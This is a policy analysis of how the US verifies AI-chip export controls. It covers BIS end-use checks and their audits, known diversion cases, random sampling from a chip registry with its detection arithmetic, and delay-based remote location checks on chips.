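| Unfavourable | There are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
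| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or had disappeared | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List |

Staff look more closely at any later licence application from a company on the watch list. After an unfavourable check, BIS also sends agents to the exporter to find out what it knew about the buyer.

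The Unverified List is a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Exporters may still sell to a listed company, but they cannot use licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying) and must obtain a signed statement about the end use before sending it goods that need no licence. A company can get off the list once BIS verifies it.

An "unverified" result is milder than an "unfavourable" one, so a company that has already resold its chips may do better to refuse a visit than to admit an officer. The Entity List reduces the advantage of refusing. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 32 companies to the list in September 2025, including some that it accused of evading end-use checks.

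### How many checks, and with what results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It completed more than 1,440 in 60 countries in 2024, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). Both totals cover every kind of controlled product, so only some of the checks concerned AI chips.

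Of the 1,840 checks, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. The number of chip applications should rise because BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026. If officials have the staff, that will give them more opportunities to visit a buyer before its chips arrive.

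The best figures on individual countries are older, covering fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS's records contain 2,988 checks for those two years, and about a tenth were post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong. The Senate staff counted 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in 48 countries over the same period. Only five of these checks were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Yet four large American chipmakers together exported nearly twelve times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021.

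BIS told the Senate staff that about 25% of its checks end as unfavourable or unverified. The share was just under 20% for the 676 checks that its system recorded as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the State Department's separate programme for arms exports found fewer than a third of its cases unfavourable in fiscal year 2025. These percentages don't measure how common diversion is, because officials mostly visit buyers they already have some reason to doubt.

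The Russian figure also combines two different results. Officers found signs of a breach in 38 cases, or 6% of the total, and could not complete the check in another 94. More data should follow. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains that an amendment to the 2018 Act requires BIS to send Congress yearly reports related to end-use checks.

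### The inspector general's audit of May 2026

The May audit covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when BIS was trying to enforce broad new controls on Russia and Belarus. The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks: all 38 unfavourable ones, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favourable ones that they picked by judgement. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the cases, and their supervisors. They had planned to assess how BIS punishes violators too, but BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened, which was too few to judge. Such cases generally take four or five years.

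The specialists selected cases haphazardly. Most did not know or did not use the document that defines which shipments count as high risk. One searched the past 12 months of records, while another searched the past five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind a selection. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS's case system, built to track investigations, could not combine data from different sources or flag risky shipments.

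Record-keeping was poor too. For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71%, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists produced documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked, but for seven they could find no documents, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final grade without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers.

The most damaging findings concern what happened after a bad result, when the visit itself had done its job:

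- Specialists opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks.
- They put the parties on the watch list promptly in only 26 of the 94 unverified cases. In 15 cases they never did so, and the longest delay was 706 days.
- BIS put none of the 29 unverified cases from 2022 on the Unverified List, and only eight of the 65 from 2023.

One company had ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

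The inspector general made six recommendations. BIS should write procedures for selecting, documenting and following up checks, and train staff to use them. It should study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools, and then introduce systematic targeting based on warning signs and trends. Supervisors should confirm that staff have completed the follow-up before a case is closed. BIS should also work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check.

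BIS accepted four of these recommendations. It rejected the cost study as redundant because it was already working on such tools as far as funding allowed, and the auditors treated that recommendation as met. BIS also refused to assess how many checks it needs, arguing that an "arbitrary number" would push staff to rush. The auditors asked BIS to reconsider, pointing out that it already sets yearly targets for checks.

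BIS wrote in its defence that comparing its checks with all American exports is misleading because most exports fall outside its authority, which is a fair point. Its argument that the share of bad results, almost 20%, shows that the checks work is much less convincing. Most of those results were visits that officers could not complete, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the specialists chose checks better than random selection would have. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

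BIS may also be slow to fix the problems. An audit in 2020 found many of the same ones. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced only explained how to enter data.

### How far the audit applies to AI chips

The auditors did not examine the trade in AI chips, which differs from the one they studied. Much of the diversion to Russia involves small electronic parts, which are cheap, hard to trace and easy to hide in ordinary commerce. AI servers are large and expensive, carry serial numbers and need a building with a strong power supply. They also have far fewer buyers. A visit to a data centre is therefore more likely than a visit to a parts dealer to show whether the goods are being used as declared.

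The weaknesses in record-keeping and follow-up probably do carry over to chip checks, because BIS uses the same procedure, grades and case system for all goods. The June audit supports this. Of the 642 verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open. Staff had never carried out 23 of these, and BIS management learned of this only from the auditors. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. The missed visits involved goods worth $1.75 million, about the price of six AI servers, so the audit is better evidence of poor supervision than of lost chips. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement in China had been inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

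Choosing whom to check may be even harder for chips than for Russian goods. The specialists depend heavily on American export records, which omit servers shipped directly from Taiwan to buyers. BIS would need sales records from Nvidia and the server makers to know whom to visit.

BIS has received money to hire more officers since the two audits. In a 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, some senators asked BIS not to reauthorise licences for Nvidia chips bound for China and middlemen in Southeast Asia until it had checked the end users independently and in person.

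### What sellers' own checks missed

Chip and server makers also visit their customers. They know what they sold and to whom, and they don't need a foreign government's permission if the customer agrees to the visit. According to the technology site Wccftech, Nvidia at one point asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in the region because it was worried that users in China had forged server serial numbers. By mid-2026 Nvidia was sending its own staff to data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had cut its list of approved customers by more than half as a result. If so, a large share of the companies on the earlier list could not meet a stricter standard, though this does not prove that they smuggled chips.

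Two cases show how badly earlier checks could fail. The first is the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes thousands of dummy servers meant to deceive audits, and dates one of those audits to August 2025, about three months after the alleged rush of shipments to China that spring.

An internal audit offers little protection when senior people in the company want the sale to go through. Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as the middleman's orders grew. According to Nonproarchive's account of the indictment, Supermicro's co-founder and its sales manager in Taiwan worked to lift the holds, and the manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The manager also allegedly helped to produce false leases to make it appear that the middleman had enough data centre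 space for its purchases.

The second case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 68,000 Blackwells, more than half of all the chips it imported. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to Bloomberg findings reposted by Crypto News Navigator. The rest may have been in storage, though six months is a long time to leave such expensive equipment idle. Either way, Nvidia had seen less than about a tenth of the Blackwells when it vouched for Megaspeed's inventory.

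Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has announced an audit that an American law firm will lead, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm's chip count will be much more useful if someone compares it, chip by chip, with the manufacturers' sales records.

Officials and politicians have become impatient with Nvidia's checks. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia's board what records supported its executives' statements that there was "no evidence" of diversion. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia would continue its site visits and also require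 neoclouds outside the United States to use its software for checking chip locations.

### Why a careful visit can still miss diversion

Better records and more officers would fix many of the faults that the auditors found, but some limits are built into the method.

A visit shows only where the chips are that day. A buyer can pass an inspection in March and ship the servers in April, and AI chips stay useful for years. Smugglers can also move quickly, and even yearly visits could easily have missed the three weeks of alleged shipments in the Supermicro case. A visit in the months afterwards might have found the servers gone, but only if the inspector could tell real servers from fakes.

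A buyer who knows the date of a check can also prepare for it. Prosecutors say this happened before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, at a warehouse belonging to the same middleman. Surveillance cameras filmed two men who allegedly unpacked dummy servers, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, moved these onto the dummies, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes.

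An inspector who compared the stickers with the shipping documents would have found that they matched. To expose the fakes, the inspector would have had to choose which boxes to open, switch on the servers and read the chips' identity electronically. None of this needs new technology, but it takes longer than reading labels and requires someone who knows the equipment. Surprise visits would also help, but BIS can rarely make them where a foreign ministry must approve the date.

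In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) still rates on-site inspections as effective but recommends keeping them for high-risk exports because they take a lot of labour. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, and someone could now generate the footage with AI. But anyone who stages an inspection with dummies must build or buy thousands of them and bring more people into the secret, and both leave evidence that prosecutors can use later.

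The third limit comes from choosing whom to visit based on suspicion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 buyers divert chips, but only 20 of those 50 look suspicious. If BIS visits the 100 most suspicious buyers and catches all 20, it finds diversion in one visit out of five, which looks like a good record, but it never visits the other 30 diverters. If more smugglers then start working through respectable companies, BIS will find fewer violations, and compliance will appear to be improving.

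Public records can expose some buyers who look respectable. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified diverted chips using six months of government documents and trade data, and believes the true number is higher. But careful smugglers leave little in public records, and the only way to give every buyer some risk of a visit is to choose part of the sample at random.

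## How would random sampling work, and how many chips must be inspected?

Inspectors need a list of chips to sample from at random. BIS has no complete list of the controlled chips outside the United States or their owners, so every serious proposal for random sampling starts by creating one. This chip registry would record each chip's unique identifier, current owner and declared location. Inspectors would pick identifiers from it at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. An owner who had sold them to China would struggle to do so.

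With random sampling, BIS could learn something about a million chips by inspecting only a few hundred. The number it would need to inspect depends on how small a diversion it wants to detect and on whether inspectors have to travel.

### The registry and the draw

Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) proposed random sampling in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, a Foreign Policy article that the newsletter ChinaTalk republished that July. Sellers would register each sale with BIS, using the identifier that every chip receives during manufacturing. They would also report second-hand sales and any chips lost or destroyed. BIS would then check a small random share of the chips to confirm that the registered owners still had them. It had already made this kind of check on larger equipment, such as the lithography machines used in chipmaking, but it could never check millions of chips one by one.

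Two longer papers followed in October 2023. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) said an exporter, re-exporter or transferor would report the chips' serial numbers (or a more secure form of device identity), their models, the end user and the building meant to house them. The US required similar reports for powerful computers in the 1990s, under a rule no longer in use. Grunewald and Aird expected the reporting to take about one full-time employee at each exporting company, since large sellers already track their products in software.

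CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) contains the most detailed design. Every two weeks BIS would draw a set of identifiers and notify the owners, who would post the chips at short notice to one of 30 overseas offices of the US Commercial Service, a trade promotion agency. Staff there would read each chip's identifier, look for tampering and check the package receipt to see where the chip had come from. They would send the chip back within a day or two.

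Later versions changed the details. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a rule that if a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible. This gives a seller a strong reason to report a sale, because otherwise it remains responsible for whatever the buyer does with the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every powerful chip in the world when it is made. In September 2026 Avellar revived the postal scheme under the name "random return requests", with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and US embassies and consulates among the collection points.

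CNAS has become more sceptical of manual checks. In 2025 it proposed a leaner rule that BIS could adopt with its existing budget and powers. Companies would notify BIS within a month when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location abroad. CNAS preferred to use software to check where the chips were, because smugglers can easily fool manual inspections and can combine many small orders into one large cluster.

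### The arithmetic of a random draw

Suppose smugglers have diverted a fraction f of the registered chips. A chip drawn at random is where it should be with probability 1 − f. If inspectors draw n chips, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of chips diverted and 100 inspections, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Rearranging gives the sample needed for a chosen detection probability P:

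n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of chips diverted | Inspections for 90% detection | Inspections for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula. A sample of 299 will detect a 1% loss equally well from a registry of 100,000 chips or of ten million. (In a very small registry slightly fewer are enough, because inspectors would not draw the same chip twice.)

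Governments, however, care more about the number of diverted chips than the percentage. As the world's stock grows, the thousands of chips in a large training cluster become a smaller share of it. CNAS wanted to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips, or 1% of the roughly one million exported by 2023. It calculated that 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of detection, and that having that chance within any six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grew to ten million, 10,000 chips would be only 0.1% of it, and about ten times as many inspections would be needed. As a rule of thumb, CNAS suggested inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year.

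At that rate, sampling works only against large diversions. The same CNAS paper said that ideally China would receive no more than tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, but its programme could not show whether that was true. To have a 90% chance of detecting 100 diverted chips among a million, inspectors would have to check about 23,000. If they checked one chip in 2,000 each year, they would have only about a 5% chance a year of picking any of a smuggler's 100 diverted chips. The alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 were probably about the size that CNAS designed the programme to catch.

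Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to proving that nobody has trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and an inspector would need to find only one chip with a trace of the forbidden training run. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, an inspector would need about 24,300 samples a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but only 60 to catch a run 400 times larger.

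Shavit also warned that several owners could each lend a few chips to the same training run, so an inspector who examined one owner at a time would see very little. Sampling from all owners as one pool addresses this problem, and it helps detect smuggling too. If 20 front companies each divert 500 chips, a random sample from the whole registry is as likely to find a missing chip as if one company had diverted 10,000.

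### Why visits cost more than the formula suggests

The formula gives the number of chips to inspect, but the amount of travel depends on how many sites hold those chips. Imagine a registry of 200 equally large data centres, four of which have sold all their chips. Two per cent of the chips are missing, so inspecting 149 randomly drawn chips gives a 95% chance of detection. Each site has a 1 − (199/200)¹⁴⁹, or about 53%, chance of having at least one of its chips drawn, so the inspectors would have to visit about 105 sites.

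Drawing sites instead of chips does not save any trips. If inspectors visit m of the 200 sites, the probability of missing all four empty ones is:

(200 − m)(199 − m)(198 − m)(197 − m) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197)

This first falls below 5% when m is 105. In this example every site is either full or empty, so inspecting a second chip at the same site adds no information.

The number of visits falls sharply if the same loss is spread over more sites:

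| How 2% of all chips went missing | Sites to visit for 95% detection | Chips to check at each |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 200 sites lost everything | 105 | 1 |
| 20 sites each lost a fifth of their chips | 28 | 14 |
| Every site lost 2% | 1 | 149 |

Inspectors would not know in advance which pattern they faced, so they would have to plan for many visits and check more than one chip at each.

A data centre that serves as a front is unlikely to be empty. Grunewald and Aird assumed that such a company would divert around 80% of its chips and keep the rest running, since a building with no servers, customers or electricity use would attract attention. An inspector walking through would see working machines, but if they asked to see two chips chosen at random from the registry, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was missing. The registry therefore makes each visit much more informative,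 though it doesn't reduce how much inspectors must travel.

A single round of 105 visits would equal about 6% of the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. It would probably take a larger share of the officers' time, because a data centre takes longer to check than a trading company's office.

### Posting chips to the inspectors

Posting the chips avoids this problem, since sending 149 parcels costs about the same whether they come from one building or 105. CNAS put the direct cost of each postal inspection at $200. Most of the budget would go on fixed costs, with about $9.9 million a year for 33 staff and about $0.8 million for a reserve of 100 chips to lend to owners while theirs were away. The total came to about $10.9 million for 500 inspections a year, or nearly $22,000 each, and $11.8 million for 5,000, or about $2,400 each.

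These are rough figures. Schneider and colleagues had estimated less than $5 million a year for 5,000 inspections three months earlier. CNAS also said that a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, but its unit costs imply almost $17 million if BIS used all of that capacity. Neither estimate includes investigating chips that failed to arrive, which could easily cost more than the inspections. For a pilot, CNAS thought BIS could set up the registry and use some of its existing checks for less than $1 million.

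To send a chip for inspection, the owner has to take it out of a working machine. CNAS guessed that about 5% of AI chips fail each year, so data centres would already be replacing 100 chips for every one sent to an inspector. That guess now looks far too high. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, data centres would replace about nine chips for every one inspected, so the added burden would still be small. Newer equipment may be more awkward, because Nvidia mounts its GB300 chips on boards that they share with an ordinary processor, and links 72 of them in one rack. Sending in one chip could mean removing a whole board.

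The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar suggests starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Weighting by risk

Most proposals would inspect some owners more than others. CNAS recommended inspecting risky buyers more and trusted cloud companies less, and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as they remained a small part of the market. This makes sense if BIS has good information about risk. But if low-risk owners face no checks, smugglers have a strong incentive to look low-risk.

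Take the same 200 data centres, with four empty ones, and suppose BIS can afford 60 visits. It considers 60 sites suspicious and 140 ordinary. It could visit 60 sites at random, visit only the suspicious ones, or mix the two by visiting 40 suspicious sites and 20 ordinary ones, drawn at random within each group. The chance of finding at least one empty site would be:

| Where the four empty sites are | Random | Suspicious only | Mixed |
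|---|---|---|---|
| All among the suspicious sites | 76% | 100% | 99% |
| Two in each group | 76% | 100% | 92% |
| All among the ordinary sites | 76% | 0% | 46% |

Visiting only suspicious sites works best until smugglers learn to avoid suspicion, and then it fails completely. The mixed plan is only slightly less effective when BIS's suspicions are right, and it still has a nearly even chance of detecting smuggling when they are wrong. The right number of visits to reserve for ordinary sites depends on how much BIS trusts its own judgement. The inspector general found that BIS specialists selected cases haphazardly, which is a reason to reserve a fairly large share.

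### Repeating the draw

A sample, like a visit, covers only one moment, so BIS would have to repeat it. If BIS spread 460 inspections a year over fortnightly draws, each draw would contain about 18 chips. If 1% of chips were missing, each draw would have about a 17% chance of including at least one of them, and six months of draws would have about a 90% chance.

Every inspected chip must go back into the pool. If BIS exempted owners who had recently passed an inspection, they would know when it was safe to sell. Frequent draws would shorten the delay between a diversion and its discovery, but not enough to stop a quick shipment. In the three weeks of the largest alleged Supermicro shipments, BIS would have made one or two draws. At best, it could expect to learn of the loss within months.

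### When an owner refuses or cannot produce a chip

Inspectors can miss diversion if they leave refusals out of the results. If 1% of chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will include three missing chips on average. If the owners of those three refuse to cooperate and BIS drops the chips from the results, it is left with 297 successful inspections and no sign of diversion. A refusal therefore has to count as a missing chip until the owner proves otherwise. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt.

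CNAS listed several responses to a chip that arrived late, showed tampering or never came. BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, visit the site, or issue a temporary denial order, which would prevent the owner from buying more controlled chips. For this to work, BIS would have to follow up much more reliably than it did after the Russia-related checks that the inspector general audited.

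However, a chip may be missing because its owner scrapped it, sold it lawfully without telling BIS, or made a mistake in the paperwork. If 1% of registry entries were wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 299 chips would produce about three false alarms even with no smuggling. An error rate that high is quite likely, given how inaccurate Nvidia's own count of Megaspeed's chips was. BIS would need to trace each missing chip before accusing anyone, and the first year or two of inspections might mostly uncover bad records.

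### From a sample to a national total

Random sampling could also provide an estimate of how many chips are missing overall, which other checks cannot. If inspectors draw 1,000 chips from a registry of a million and 20 are missing, the best estimate is that 2% of all registered chips, or 20,000, are missing. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12,000 to 31,000, which is far narrower than the range CNAS estimated for smuggling in 2024.

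If all 299 chips in a sample are in place, BIS can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the registry is missing. In a registry of a million chips, however, almost 10,000 could still be missing.

A risk-weighted sample can also produce an estimate if BIS records each site's chance of selection. In the mixed plan above, inspectors visit 40 of the 60 suspicious sites, so each empty site they find in that group represents 1.5 empty sites. They visit 20 of the 140 ordinary sites, so each empty site in that group represents seven. Visits based purely on suspicion can't produce such an estimate, because any number of chips could be missing from the sites that inspectors would never visit.

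Sampling chips site by site gives a less precise estimate of how many are missing than drawing the same number from across the registry, because chips tend to disappear together. The estimate also covers only registered chips, and investigators would still have to find out how many of the missing ones had gone to China.

### How a smuggler could cheat

The calculations so far assume that inspecting a diverted chip always exposes the diversion. If it does so only with probability q, the chance of detecting any diversion becomes 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. With 1% of chips diverted (f = 0.01), a 95% chance of detection requires 299 inspections if q is 1, 598 if q is 0.5, and 2,995 if q is 0.1, while no number is enough if q is 0.

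**Copied identifiers.** A smuggler can move a serial number sticker to a cheaper chip or a dummy, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. But serial numbers are often burned into the chip as well, and advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key. Avellar suggests screening chips by serial number, then powering them up to confirm their identity with the key. Shavit cautions that a skilled attacker with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but adds that most such attacks leave damage an inspector could see.

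A smuggler can't pass an inspection with a chip borrowed from another owner if the inspector asks for a specific identifier, but can bring the real chip back. If one in every 2,000 chips is inspected each year, an owner who has diverted 10,000 can expect about five requests a year for them. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes around four hours, so a courier could return each chip within the 24 to 48 hours that Avellar allows, then post it locally with a genuine receipt. CNAS assumed that returning a chip from China in time would be impractical or easy to detect, which seems too optimistic for Southeast Asia.

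This is probably the most serious weakness of the postal scheme. BIS could ask some owners to show the chosen chip on live video within an hour, or send an inspector without warning where the host government allowed it. It could also ask for many chips from one site at once, which would be harder to arrange from abroad. All of these would cost more than a parcel, and some honest owners would miss the short deadlines.

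Companies may fail to report chip sales to a registry, and many resellers are small and outside the United States. Grunewald and Aird regard this as a major challenge for a registry and a reason to combine it with random inspections. A dishonest owner risks little by hiding a sale if nobody checks. Random inspections would reveal the sale if inspectors selected that chip and its registered owner could not produce it. The owner would then have good reason to name the buyer.

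Small transactions are harder to cover. Under the 2025 CNAS proposal, companies would report only changes that involved more than 100 items. If an item is an ordinary server with eight chips, 800 chips could change hands without a report. Grunewald and Aird assumed that a typical shell company would buy about 100 chips a year from each distributor, well below 800.

A registry that started with new exports would omit every chip sold earlier, including most or all of Megaspeed's. BIS could ask manufacturers for past sales records and require current owners to declare what they hold, but it would have no record with which to catch an owner who had already sold the chips and did not say so. Smugglers would also have reason to seek out unregistered chips. This gap should shrink as data centres replace old equipment, since newer chips are far more powerful.

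A registry of exports would also miss chips smuggled directly out of the United States, as allegedly happened in the Florida case, because smugglers do not declare them as controlled exports. Grunewald and Aird suggested requiring reports of domestic sales too, but were unsure whether BIS has the authority. Shavit would count chips earlier, as they leave the few factories able to make them. Comparing output with registrations would show how many chips were unaccounted for, though not where they were.

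### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also relies on sampling. It starts from the amount that would matter, 8 kilograms for plutonium, and plans its inspections around the chance of detecting a loss of that size. CNAS's target of 10,000 chips serves the same purpose, but experts have much better evidence for how much plutonium a bomb requires than for how many chips a dangerous AI programme would need.

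Shavit estimated that policing very large training runs in a world with ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. For the same number of chips, detecting smuggling on the scale that worried CNAS would take only about 5,000 inspections.

Nuclear inspections have also shown the limits of checking what a country declares. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on inspecting facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country, as Avellar recounts. Chip inspections could fail in the same way, finding every registered chip in its rack while a data centre full of unregistered ones ran elsewhere. BIS would still need trade data, informants and intelligence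 to find such a site.

### What exists so far

No such programme was operating in early December 2026. Avellar classifies random return requests as "novel", meaning nobody yet uses them to verify export controls, and describes the registry as something BIS could create. The sample tests in the H200 sales policy only confirm the chips' specifications before export.

Some existing reporting duties could supply part of a registry. Foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule added another source. It exempts American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries only if certain reports reach the government, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips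 must file these reports. Both sets of reports mostly cover companies that BIS already trusts. For other buyers in those five countries, the new licence applications will show what each one ordered, but not what it still has.

Congress has come closer to requiring chip tracking than random inspection. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require some way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are only one of several options in the bill, and that this wording doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could also rely on companies' own attestations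 or on signals from the chips.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The bill, which the House had not yet voted on, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. If it becomes law, companies' tracking records could be the basis for a registry, but BIS would still need the staff and authority to sample chips from it and demand to see them.

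## Can a chip's location be checked without a visit?

At the sampling rates CNAS proposed, inspectors would never ask to see most chips. A remote location check could cover every chip switched on and connected to a network, every day if necessary. The main proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a computer in a known place. Signals take time to travel, so a chip that responds quickly enough must be nearby.

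### From a delay to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted computer, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key built into it and sends the result back.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

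Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answers in advance and store them on a machine near the server. The signature prevents a different chip from answering. The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent to it, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in the round trip, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip take time to process the message. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists estimating distance from delay among the method's technical difficulties.

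If the server is in Singapore, a reply from Hainan, the nearest sizeable Chinese territory, takes about 20 milliseconds even under perfect conditions, because the island is almost 2,000 km away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could reply in as little as 3 milliseconds. Any reply within 10 milliseconds would comfortably rule out China. The same server would be much less useful for a chip in Bangkok, because the reply would take at least 14 milliseconds and ordinary network delays could easily push it past 20. A server in Bangkok would solve the problem, but the chip would have to answer within about 8 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only about 830 km away.

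Several servers can narrow down the chip's location, since it must be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and says a network aimed at detecting smuggling could be smaller.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than delay-based methods, but it is a poor choice when the owner may be lying. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper behind much of the later work, says that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and that the real signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. It estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one building in Johor from another.

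At least one published trial has tested the method on a rented cloud machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared measured round-trip times with the machine's true site and with 11 false data centre locations around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the 11 false ones. The method discarded one of the 169 measuring points that responded, because its recorded location was wrong and made its reply look physically impossible. An enforcement agency would want to run its own measuring points, or at least confirm the locations of those it uses.

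Checking location remotely would cost little. IAPS estimated that a simple software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. For a larger scheme, Avellar estimates less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The $12.5 million figure is close to CNAS's estimate for inspecting a few thousand chips by post.

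### What a fast reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that the chip's key is within a certain distance of the server. If the key has never left the chip, the chip is within that distance too. Dummy servers of the kind that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case would fail this check because they could not sign the reply.

Like a physical inspection, the check does not show who is using the chip. It also cannot find a chip that is switched off. Avellar notes that it works only once chips are installed and networked, so it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. For example, if the Megaspeed Blackwells that Nvidia's staff did not see were in boxes in a warehouse, the check could not have located them.

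Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, summarised a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers. Such trackers can follow a box that is never opened, but investigators must know which shipments to choose, and a smuggler who finds one can throw it away.

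### How an owner could fake the result

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this is not very useful because it only makes the chip look further away. Added delay cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore; at most, it makes the location too uncertain for the result to mean anything, which is itself a reason to investigate.

Speeding up the reply is harder. IAPS warns about "dark fibre", private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This helps a smuggler only if inspectors assume ordinary internet speeds. If they assume 100,000 km per second, they will read a 10-millisecond reply as a distance of 500 km or less, but on a fast private line the chip could be almost 1,000 km away. Inspectors can avoid this mistake by assuming the full speed of fibre, but then they need more landmarks, because each one rules out less territory. For complete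 safety they would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which some radio links and newer hollow fibres approach. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply would then be 1,500 km.

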